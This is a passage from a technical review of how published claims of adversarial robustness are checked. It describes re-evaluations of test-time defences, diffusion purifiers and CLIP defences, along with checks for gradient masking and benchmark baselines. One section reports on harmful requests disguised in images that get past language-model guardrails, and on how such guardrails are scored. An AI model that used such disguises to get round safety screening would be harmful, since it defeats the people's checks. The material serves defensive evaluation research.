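HD has a similar weakness. It relies on wrong labels being easier to overturn than right ones, but an attacker can search the images that the base model still gets right for those where the right label is overturned first.

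### SODEF and the images that AutoAttack left alone

SODEF's loss of 1.7 points is small, but it first appeared to be a gain. Its final features z change over time according to dz/dt = f(z), where f is a trained network. Training encourages each class's features to lie near a stable equilibrium, a point to which the system returns after a small disturbance. For a linear system, this requires every eigenvalue of the system's matrix to have a negative real part, which makes disturbances decay exponentially.

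This protects the features only from disturbances small enough to leave them near the right equilibrium. A tiny change to an image can change the features a lot before the differential equation begins, and the system may then settle at the wrong equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove that, when the features fill a continuous region, no continuous f can make almost every point in it a stable equilibrium.

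They added SODEF to a TRADES model and reported results for each part of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Base model | With SODEF | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% | +14.82 |
| AutoPGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% | +10.45 |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% | +28.74 |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% | +3.09 |
| All four, image by image | 53.69% | 57.76% | +4.07 |

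Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, is the weakest against the base model and the strongest against SODEF. The damping that should protect the features may be hiding the gradients instead, because if the system maps nearby inputs to almost the same output, the loss becomes nearly flat between them.

Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. On CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they varied how long the differential equation runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% at a time of 6, 30.66% at 7 and 78.80% at 8, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. The attack may have stopped working, although a real improvement that abrupt is possible. In some of their CIFAR-10 tests, perturbations from another network did more damage than direct attacks, and Kang and colleagues suggested gradient masking as a possible reason.

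A transfer attack avoids the problem, since the attacker can compute gradients on the base model. When Croce and colleagues tried this with AutoAttack's output, SODEF appeared to help even more than its developers had claimed:

| Images used against SODEF | Robust accuracy | G |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's output for the base model | 60.9% | +7.0 |
| AutoPGD perturbations of the images, computed on the base model | 52.2% | −1.7 |

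The first line is misleading because AutoAttack returns the original image when none of its four attacks changes the label. The base model's robust accuracy was 53.9%, so more than half of the "attacked" images were unperturbed test images. As expected, SODEF classified nearly all of these correctly.

This test can count images that the defence rescues but hardly any that it breaks. The base model withstood the attack on 539 of every 1,000 images, and the attack returned those images unaltered, so SODEF could get one wrong only by misclassifying a clean image. Any of the other 461 that SODEF classified correctly counted as a rescue. Such a test will show a gain for almost any defence with good clean accuracy, even one that moves images at random.

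The remedy is to keep a perturbation for every image, including those where the attack failed against the base model. A perturbation that brings an image close to the base model's boundary without crossing it may well cross the defended model's slightly different boundary. With such perturbations, SODEF classified 87 fewer images per 1,000 correctly, which turned the apparent gain into a loss.

Even the 52.2% may be generous to SODEF, because the transferred perturbations make no use of its design.

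### How firm the verdicts are

Croce and colleagues tested on about 1,000 images because attacks on these defences are slow. One evaluation of the self-supervised purifier takes as long as 518 ordinary predictions, even without computing gradients. With this sample size, the unpaired standard error of each measured loss is about 2.2 points, as in the earlier calculation for HD.

For the four defences that lost robust accuracy, the next table compares the measured gain with the gain implied by the developers' figures. The implied gain is the reported robust accuracy minus the base model's accuracy in Croce and colleagues' tests.

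| Defence | Implied gain | Measured gain | 95% interval for measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | +3.9 | −1.7 | −6.1 to +2.7 |
| HD | +2.7 | −2.0 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| AID-purifier | +3.4 | −5.5 | −9.9 to −1.1 |
| Contrastive purifier | +4.4 | −1.0 | −5.3 to +3.3 |

Only AID-purifier's interval lies entirely below zero. The losses for SODEF, HD and the contrastive purifier could each be due to chance, and so could their average of 1.6 points. A paired test might settle this, but it needs counts of the images each defence rescued and broke. Croce and colleagues concluded in a conference talk that these defences often degrade a robust base model. For three of the four, it is safer to conclude that they don't noticeably improve it.

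The intervals are more damaging to the original claims, because the implied gain lies above the interval in every row, though only narrowly for HD. This comparison is rough because the developers' figures may come from different test images. SODEF's developers tested both models themselves, and their gain of 4.1 points is also outside the interval.

Attack strength affects the comparison, as does sampling. The defended models' figures are probably more inflated than the base models', for the reason given earlier, and correcting for this would make the losses larger and the gains smaller.

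Differences in implementation could instead make a defence look weaker than it is. Croce and colleagues had to reimplement some of the defences, and a mistake could have weakened one. They also ran the contrastive purifier with smaller batches than its developers had used. That defence compares each image with others in the batch, so a smaller batch might make it less effective. The measured loss was one point, so this alone could have turned a gain into a loss.

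None of these doubts affects the large corrections much. Sampling error can't explain a fall from 65.1% to 12.6%, or from 69.7% to 33.7%. The anti-adversary result follows from how the defence works, so it doesn't depend on statistics.

### Replies and later attempts

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still regard adaptive test-time defences as promising. In principle, a defence that reacts to each input could leave clean images almost untouched and intervene more on attacked ones, which a static model can't do. Test-time adaptation already helps with natural changes in images, such as those caused by a different camera or bad weather. These nine defences fell short, but that doesn't mean every possible one must.

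The closed-loop control team's follow-up paper appeared a few months later. It doesn't cite the re-evaluation, but it does include a white-box test. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three networks that the team had already trained with TRADES:

| Network | Base model | Attacker unaware of the control | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 66.61% | 48.77% |
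| ResNet-34 | 49.31% | 65.49% | 49.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.68% | 65.17% | 48.98% |

The gain is 16 to 18 points against an unaware attacker but only 0.05 to 0.65 points against one with full access, even though the team trained the control for the full-access test on attacked images. Chen, Li and Zhang describe the average white-box improvement as 0.5% to 1%, but their figures average 0.33 points. The unpaired standard error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about 0.7 points, so none of the three white-box gains is distinguishable from zero by that measure.

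They present full access as a worst case, because an operator wouldn't normally publish the control. The larger gain then depends on secrecy, and would disappear if somebody leaked the auxiliary networks, which an operator can't replace as quickly as a password. The gain may also be overstated for the same reason as SODEF's, if the team reused AutoAttack's output for the base models.

Other researchers have turned to new designs. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, 2022) adjusts inputs so that an image's features change consistently when the image is transformed. It reports better robustness on four datasets, some of which involve outlining objects. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim, 2026) presents a test-time defence, requiring no retraining, for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It reports consistent improvements on 20 datasets. Like the original figures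 for the nine defences, these results are the developers' own measurements.

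## Checks that separate a real gain from a failed attack

Many published gains have disappeared once somebody attacked the defence properly. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in seven of nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of those thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks, but weak ones.

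Most defences never get a second evaluation. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-tested earlier defences. Re-testing is also slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Readers therefore often have only the developers' own figures, and need ways to use them to tell whether the attack worked.

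### What a working attack looks like

Many of the checks that Carlini and colleagues propose compare two attacks on the same model, where one attack can do everything the other can. If the more capable attack finds fewer mistakes, something is wrong with it, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. These checks don't require knowing the true robust accuracy.

| Check | Result if the attack works | Likely cause if it doesn't |
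|---|---|---|
| Several steps against one | PGD leaves lower accuracy than FGSM | Bad step size or misleading gradients |
| Larger budget | Accuracy never rises as ε grows | The search gets stuck |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack is faulty |
| White-box against black-box | Gradient-based attacks do more damage | Gradient masking |
| Adaptive against standard | The adaptive attack does the most damage | The attack targets the wrong part of the defence |
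| Twice as many steps | Accuracy stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Random draws held fixed | The attack succeeds | A fault unrelated to randomness |
| Perturbations from the base model | They do less damage than a direct attack | The direct attack is failing |

Gradients can be useless to an attack in several ways. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the types that Athalye and colleagues identified. "Shattered" gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its input. "Stochastic" gradients depend on random draws at inference. Others are too small or too large.

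The clearest test is an attack with a very large budget. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square one label, so it can't get more than 10% of CIFAR-10's test images right. With no limit, accuracy should be zero, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

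*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballot papers, reports a recent failure of this check. With ε at 255/255, the whole pixel range, the iterative attack MIM still left one network with 16% accuracy. For another version of the network, single-step FGSM was the only attack to reduce accuracy to zero, so the iterative attacks also failed the first check in the table. The paper attributes these failures to masked gradients under the cross-entropy loss. These networks had no special defence, so masking can also inflate a base model's robust accuracy, which makes a defence's gain look too small.

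Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks image by image. The gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on an image where the gradient-based attack fails. SODEF, the differential-equation defence in the previous section, failed this check because Square Attack lowered its accuracy more than AutoPGD did. The comparison is less informative for random defences, since randomness hinders gradient-free attacks too. An evaluator can hold the random draws fixed, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness.

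The last check in the table, which transfers perturbations from the base model to the defended one, takes little extra work because anyone measuring a gain already has the base model. Croce and colleagues used it on several of the nine test-time defences, and it revealed SODEF's weakness once they kept a perturbation for every image. Transferred perturbations that do less damage than a direct attack aren't strong evidence for the defence, since the two models may have different weak points.

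It also helps to attack the model with the defence removed. Developers often add parts that aren't meant to provide robustness, such as a change that restores clean accuracy. If a model with only those parts still looks robust, the attack has probably failed.

An attack also needs enough steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so stopping an attack while accuracy is still falling is hard to justify.

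A failed check shows that the measured robust accuracy is probably too high, but not by how much, and the defence may still provide some robustness. Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences of its time, failed at least one.

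### Two automated tests

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate part of this work by inspecting how an attack progresses on each image. Their six indicators look for:

- gradients that are missing or zero
- an unstable loss around the input
- an attack that passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point
- a search that stopped before it had converged
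- perturbations that fool the attacker's substitute model but not the defended one
- an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation

Each indicator suggests a way to fix the attack. For instance, if the attack found an adversarial example and then moved past it, the evaluator should keep the best point instead of the last.

The binarization test, from Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The tester replaces the classifier's final layer with a new two-class layer, trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, and then runs the developers' attack on this modified model. A sound attack should succeed every time, so any failure is due to the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* reports that the original evaluations of eleven out of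 thirteen published defences failed the test.

The indicators help explain why an attack fails, and the binarization test shows how often it fails. But adversarial examples may be easier to find in the test's modified model than in the original, so an attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the original model.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" (2024) makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also argued that the attacks were working, because optimising a blank image for a class such as "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggests that the gradients carry useful information.

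Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran the binarization test with the original evaluation code, which passed only 60% of the time. They then retrained the defence from its public code and strengthened the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
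| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD transferred from a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws (EoT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The better of this attack and one based on AutoPGD, for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

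Plain PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, which was a sign that AutoAttack wasn't working well. Much of the problem came from the rule that combines the layers' scores. It rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, which masks the gradient. Replacing this rule with an average gave the attackers a usable gradient, and the resulting perturbations also fooled the original defence.

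With 100 images, the sampling error on the last CIFAR-10 figure is about 3 points. A standard network scores close to zero at this budget, so the defence's gain on CIFAR-10 is probably no more than about 11 points, compared with the 62 points estimated with AutoAttack. The cat-like features were poor evidence of robustness.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation wrongly put robust accuracy near zero because its attack exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to the image, as Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds, and each round could change the image by 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original. After four rounds, the total change was about 30.5/255. One example reached 83/255, which is obvious to the eye, and twenty rounds could reach 160/255. An attack that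 exceeds the limit gives no upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, so it can make a sound defence look useless.

The attackers acknowledged the error, and the table above contains their corrected results. They now recommend saving the final images to disk and evaluating them with a separate program, which can compare each image with the original and reject any that exceed the budget.

Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version that uses all 54 layers of the network. The 13.6% is for the smaller public version, so the two results don't conflict, and both are upper bounds. He also argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 change what the picture shows. When he showed a lecture audience two altered images with a short list of possible labels, most people chose the model's labels, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If this happens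 often, some of the counted errors aren't mistakes. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are little evidence for that, and they can't account for a fall from 62% to 11%.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers, like the score-based purifier in the previous section, add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. Developers hoped the output would look like natural data, whatever the attacker had added. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) point out in *DiffBreak* that the generative model is a neural network, so an attacker who differentiates through it can steer its output. They tested two purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, and found problems with the gradients and the scoring in earlier evaluations.

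Differentiating through every step takes a lot of memory, so some evaluators used approximate gradients. Others stored only part of the calculation and recomputed the rest, but Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in all the existing programs for doing this. Rounding sometimes made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. GDMP compares the partly cleaned image with the original input as it goes, and earlier programs left this comparison out of the gradient. Many evaluations also averaged over too few random draws, which made the gradient noisy.

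When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and kept the old scoring rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 48.05%, and GDMP's fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. Their attack used only 10 steps, while earlier attacks used up to 100.

The old scoring rule was to purify each attacked image once and check the label. Since purification is random, the same image may be right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaged over many test images, one run each still gives a fair estimate of how often a single submission of the final image gets the right label, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling the rule statistically invalid. But the estimate doesn't cover an attacker who can resubmit the image. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on some image, it has only about a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

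Kassis and colleagues therefore used ten purifications and two stricter rules. One requires all ten labels to be right. The other takes a majority vote, which amounts to a different defence that does ten times as much work per image. A separate experiment on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier, gave these robust accuracies:

| Purifier | Gradient | All ten right | Majority right |
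|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA (approximate) | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA (approximate) | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

Even a standard adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence. BPDA broke many older defences, but evaluating DiffPure with it overstates majority-vote accuracy by 33 points.

The "all ten" figures could also be somewhat too low for an attacker with only ten submissions. The attack tests ten purifications at every step and counts a success as soon as one fails, so over up to 100 steps it has many chances to succeed by luck. The measured robust accuracy of a random defence therefore isn't necessarily an upper bound. DiffPure still has some gain over a standard classifier, which scores about zero at this budget.

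The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Ordinary software doesn't compute the gradient through the guidance by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to use. With the correct gradient and 128 purifications per image, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% if every purified copy had to be classified correctly.

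Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across many pixels. It reduced the accuracy of every majority-vote defence they tested to 3.13% or less. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so these results aren't directly comparable with the others. They show a weakness that matters to an operator, but they don't refute a claim of robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

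### Test-time defences for CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each possible label. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a model of this size and can make it worse at recognising new kinds of image, so many developers use test-time defences instead. The reported robustness gains from these defences are often around 50 points or more.

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) detects suspicious images by measuring how strongly CLIP's internal features react to noise, then adds more noise to counter the attack. Across 16 datasets, it raised average robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255 from 2.70% to 55.11%, and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.12 points. The 52-point gain was measured against an attacker who knew CLIP's weights but not that there was a defence, so it doesn't show how well the method works when an attacker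 looks for one.

The AutoAttack results contain two warning signs. First, AutoAttack is much stronger than ten-step PGD and reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 2.70% to 0.07%, but the defended model scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, at 56.86%. A rival defence, TTC, fell from 39.17% under PGD to 6.89% under AutoAttack. Second, the AutoAttack comparison's results for another defence, HD, match undefended CLIP's on every dataset, both with and without an attack. HD's average clean accuracy is 48.99% in the PGD comparison and 61.29% in the AutoAttack one. Clean accuracy can't depend on which attack the evaluator runs afterwards, so HD was probably not switched on in the AutoAttack comparison.

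*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) shows even more clearly how a reader can spot a failed attack. The defence flips and rotates the image to make five extra views and records how CLIP's representation shifts each time. If the shifts all point the same way, it treats the image as attacked and moves the representation in that direction. Under PGD at 4/255, average robust accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 0.11% to 80.94%.

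The defended model's clean accuracy was only 60.20%, and its true robust accuracy can't exceed that. When Su and Balogh raised the budget to 127.5/255, enough to turn any image grey, accuracy on six of the datasets rose from 81.36% to 88.74%. This result fails two more of the checks, because accuracy shouldn't rise with the budget and should fall to chance or below when the attack can turn every image grey.

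Su and Balogh noticed that PGD pushes CLIP's representation directly away from the true label, so the direction of the push reveals the label, and ATAC reverses the push. Attacks that revealed less about the true label lowered accuracy on the six datasets to between 35% and 54%. Su and Balogh then designed an attack on the whole defence, which reduced ATAC's accuracy from 76.67% to 7.21% on six datasets, only two of which were among the earlier six. They call the remaining robustness "nontrivial", but the 7.21% is an upper bound, and about nine-tenths of the original gain has gone.

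*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a related scoring error, which it calls label leakage. If CLIP mislabels a clean image and the evaluator attacks it anyway, the attack pushes the representation further from the true class. The defence reverses the push, which may put the image in the right class for the first time, and the evaluator then credits the defence with rescuing it. *ReACT-CLIP* avoids this by attacking only images that undefended CLIP gets right. Another solution, which follows from the definition of robust accuracy, is to count "no change" as one of the attacks and mark an image as correct only if the defended model also gets the unaltered version right. That keeps the score at or below clean accuracy, though it doesn't make a weak attack stronger.

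*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026), an ICML paper, tested six recent CLIP defences and found that all fail under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence decides whether to intervene using a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images. An attacker who knows this can manipulate the measurement. FPT-Noise and ATAC also depend on such a measurement, so they may have the same weakness whether or not they were among the six.

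*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that a new defence raises CLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0.6% to 60.7%. The first thing to check about such a large gain is whether the attack included the defence.

### MeanSparse: a small gain with masked gradients

MeanSparse is a harder case, because the claimed gain is small and its developers ran several of the right checks. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a trained network and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel. Before every activation function, they replace any value a that lies close to the mean:

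a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise a stays as it is.

The method is based on the idea that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. α controls how much of this variation the method removes. Inside the band around the mean, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. The method therefore masks gradients by design, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge.

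The main result is for a large network, WideResNet-94-16, but most of the checks use a much smaller ResNet-18. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with α = 0.2 for ResNet-18. All the base models except the last had adversarial training.

| Network | Attack | Budget | Base model | With MeanSparse | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | +1.57 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD | 8/255 | 49.12% | 50.37% | +1.25 |
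| ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 8/255 | 57.37% | 60.30% | +2.93 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 51.56% | 53.89% | +2.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Adaptive PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 51.56% | 53.56% | +2.00 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD | 1/255 | 81.10% | 80.97% | −0.13 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD | 2/255 | 77.72% | 77.60% | −0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD | 16/255 | 11.97% | 13.41% | +1.44 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | AutoPGD | 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

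Several of these results suggest that the gain is real. The improvement also appears under Square Attack, which uses no gradients and, as it should, does less damage than AutoPGD. Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and the small losses at 1/255 and 2/255 are roughly as expected from the drop in clean accuracy from 84.59% to 84.32%. The method has no useful effect on a standard network at 8/255, where a defence that worked only by hiding gradients might have shown a large gain.

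The adaptive attack is less reassuring. It left the defended ResNet-18 with 53.56% accuracy, while ordinary AutoPGD had already reduced the same model to 50.37%, so it doesn't tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack's design may also weaken it. It adds a penalty for changing any feature that starts inside the band, on the grounds that MeanSparse would cancel the change. But the penalty also discourages larger changes that would move the feature out of the band, where they would take full effect.

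The ImageNet results contain another inconsistency. With MeanSparse added to a Swin-L network, Amini and colleagues report 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack but 61.78% under 50-step PGD, which should be the weaker attack. The clean accuracies in the two tests differ by 0.02 points, so the settings may not be identical. The gap between the attacks is small, but it suggests that AutoAttack has trouble with the defended model. On the undefended Swin-L, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack (59.56%) than under PGD (61.42%), as expected.

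Amini and colleagues don't report a transfer test from the base model, although the two networks share all their weights. They also don't try an attack that uses only the predicted label, and they stop increasing the perturbation size at 16/255, before accuracy reaches zero. Most importantly, they don't replace the zero gradient with a usable one. MeanSparse leaves most large deviations unchanged and changes small ones only slightly, so treating it as the identity on the backward pass is an obvious use of BPDA.

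AutoPGD with BPDA, the missing check, lowers the accuracy of the WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse to 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below its base model. On 10,000 images, a difference that small could be chance, so it doesn't show that MeanSparse reduces robustness. But the result removes the evidence for the 1.57-point gain. The gains on ResNet-18 would need the same test before anyone relied on them.

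### What the evaluation lets the defence see

An evaluation can also be unfair to the attacker by giving the defence information that it wouldn't have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied this with guardrails, separate classifiers that screen requests to a language model. The user gets a fixed refusal if the guardrail blocks a request, but the model may still refuse a request that the guardrail lets through. Published safety figures usually count both kinds of refusal as the guardrail's successes.

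The fixed wording makes it easy to count them separately. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests per test through the same text-only guardrail to two models, and varied what the guardrail could read:

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
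| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. But it arises easily in testing, because some evaluation programs store only one version of each prompt and pass it to every part of the defence. A different defence, which re-checks the model's answers, appeared to reduce attack success on one model by 63 points when it was given the plain request. When it was given only the disguised request, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

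The guardrail's share of refusals can overstate its gain, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the gain requires a run without the guardrail, as it does for an image classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with requests inside images, a guardrail that can read images and one that can't looked almost equally good on a model that refuses most such requests by itself, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100. On a model that usually answers them, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 2% with the guardrail that reads images, and about 60% with either of two text-only guardrails.

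## Benchmark comparisons of adversarially trained and standard models

Adversarial training has faced years of strong attacks and still shows a large robustness gain over standard training. Its cost in clean accuracy is harder to pin down, because the answer depends on which standard model supplies the baseline. An early CIFAR-10 comparison, which Raghunathan and colleagues take as their starting point, shows the typical pattern:

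| | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training plus unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.2% | 87.3% | 89.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 3.5% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| Clean cost L | – | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Robustness gain G | – | +42.3 | +59.0 |

The figures in the middle column match those for Mądry and colleagues' network under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A better attack on the standard network could raise G by at most 3.5 points. A better attack on the robust network would lower G, but probably not by much. In Croce and colleagues' analysis of the public contest to break that network, the two best attacks were only 0.03 points apart. The network in the last column used a variant of TRADES, so the unlabelled images may not account for all of its advantage.

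### How the main leaderboard admits and scores models

Newer figures mostly come from RobustBench, which fixes one perturbation budget for each leaderboard. It uses the usual budgets for the CIFAR datasets and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. To enter a model, developers need a public paper and must share the trained weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark entries without weights as unverified and may remove them later. They also mark models trained with extra data, which tends to raise both standard and robust accuracy.

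Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy found. This is why MeanSparse ranks below its base model on CIFAR-10 despite its higher AutoAttack score.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of one model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%.

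RobustBench lists one standard network on its leaderboard for corrupted images, but it does not give each entry a standard counterpart with the same architecture and training data. Readers therefore cannot tell how much clean accuracy an entry gave up. Standard networks have a robust accuracy of about zero at these perturbation budgets, so they do not help rank defences. Bunzel suggests that habit is another reason researchers in this field compare their models with earlier robust ones.

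### VanillaBench and its several baselines

With VanillaBench, Bunzel tries to supply the missing figures for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench boards, comparing each model's clean accuracy with several references. Three come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results: the best standard model, the median one, and the best one up to the year in which the robust model appeared. Another is a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel subtracts the reference accuracy from the robust model's accuracy, so a reported gap of −12.0 points is a clean-accuracy loss L of 12.0. The table gives the mean loss for each board.

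| Board | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | L, best model | L, median model | L, best of that year | L, matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

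On ImageNet, the accuracy loss from adversarial training almost halves if the reference is the median model instead of the best. But the median is a rather arbitrary reference. The 105 ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and the lowest include models that learned from only one or a few examples per class. The CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries, so adding or removing a few could shift their medians.

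Matching by year changes almost nothing because standard models reached their highest accuracy early. The best one had 99.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and 99.50% in 2020, and no model on the list has beaten that since. Bunzel also excluded standard models that had used extra training data, but the best score stayed the same on all three datasets. The site may not have labeled some models that were trained on very large outside datasets.

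The best standard model is a sensible reference for someone who can deploy any classifier, since it is the model they would give up by choosing a robust one. But it differs from the robust model in architecture, size and pretraining as well as in the defence, so a standard model with the same architecture is a better reference for estimating the effect of adversarial training itself.

The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard average 93.7% clean accuracy, against 87.5% for the whole leaderboard. The top models tend to be larger, newer and trained on more data, all of which also help on clean images, so the difference doesn't show that robustness raises clean accuracy.

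### How good the matches are

Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 of the matches are exact. The other 94 are proxies, meaning related architectures with published standard accuracy. With exact matches only, the mean accuracy loss is 7.9 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, 4.0 on the ℓ2 leaderboard and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. All ImageNet matches count as exact.

Some of the proxies look doubtful. Many of the leading entries use WideResNet-70-16, a large network whose CIFAR-10 reference accuracy, 95.34%, is taken from the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Yet WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller, has a reference accuracy of 96.0%. WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well, in which case VanillaBench understates these entries' loss of accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

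On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way, and it is much larger. The top model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported gap of −20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 figure. The CIFAR-100 reference for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, and using it would reduce the gap to 5.6 points. The mean gap of 17.5 points for this leaderboard is therefore probably too high, while the 14.0 from exact matches is based on only ten models.

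Bunzel counts only two robust models that beat their matched baseline, one by 0.40 points on the ℓ2 board and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper's discussion of the ℓ2 board includes a third, a MeanSparse model that is 0.17 points ahead. Both ℓ2 cases depend on proxy baselines, since every exactly matched model on that board is at least 0.84 points below its baseline. The MeanSparse model would be half a point behind if it were compared with WideResNet-28-10, which scores 96.0%.

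The ImageNet comparison depends on how the standard models were trained. Bunzel took their accuracies from torchvision, a software library that offers two sets of weights for many networks, and used the set from the original training recipe. The improved recipe would raise the baseline, and the 0.39-point lead might disappear.

About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ boards used extra training data, but their matched standard networks generally did not. Extra data improve the robust models' clean accuracy, so the comparison wrongly attributes some of that benefit to adversarial training and underestimates L.

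### Comparisons that hold the network and data fixed

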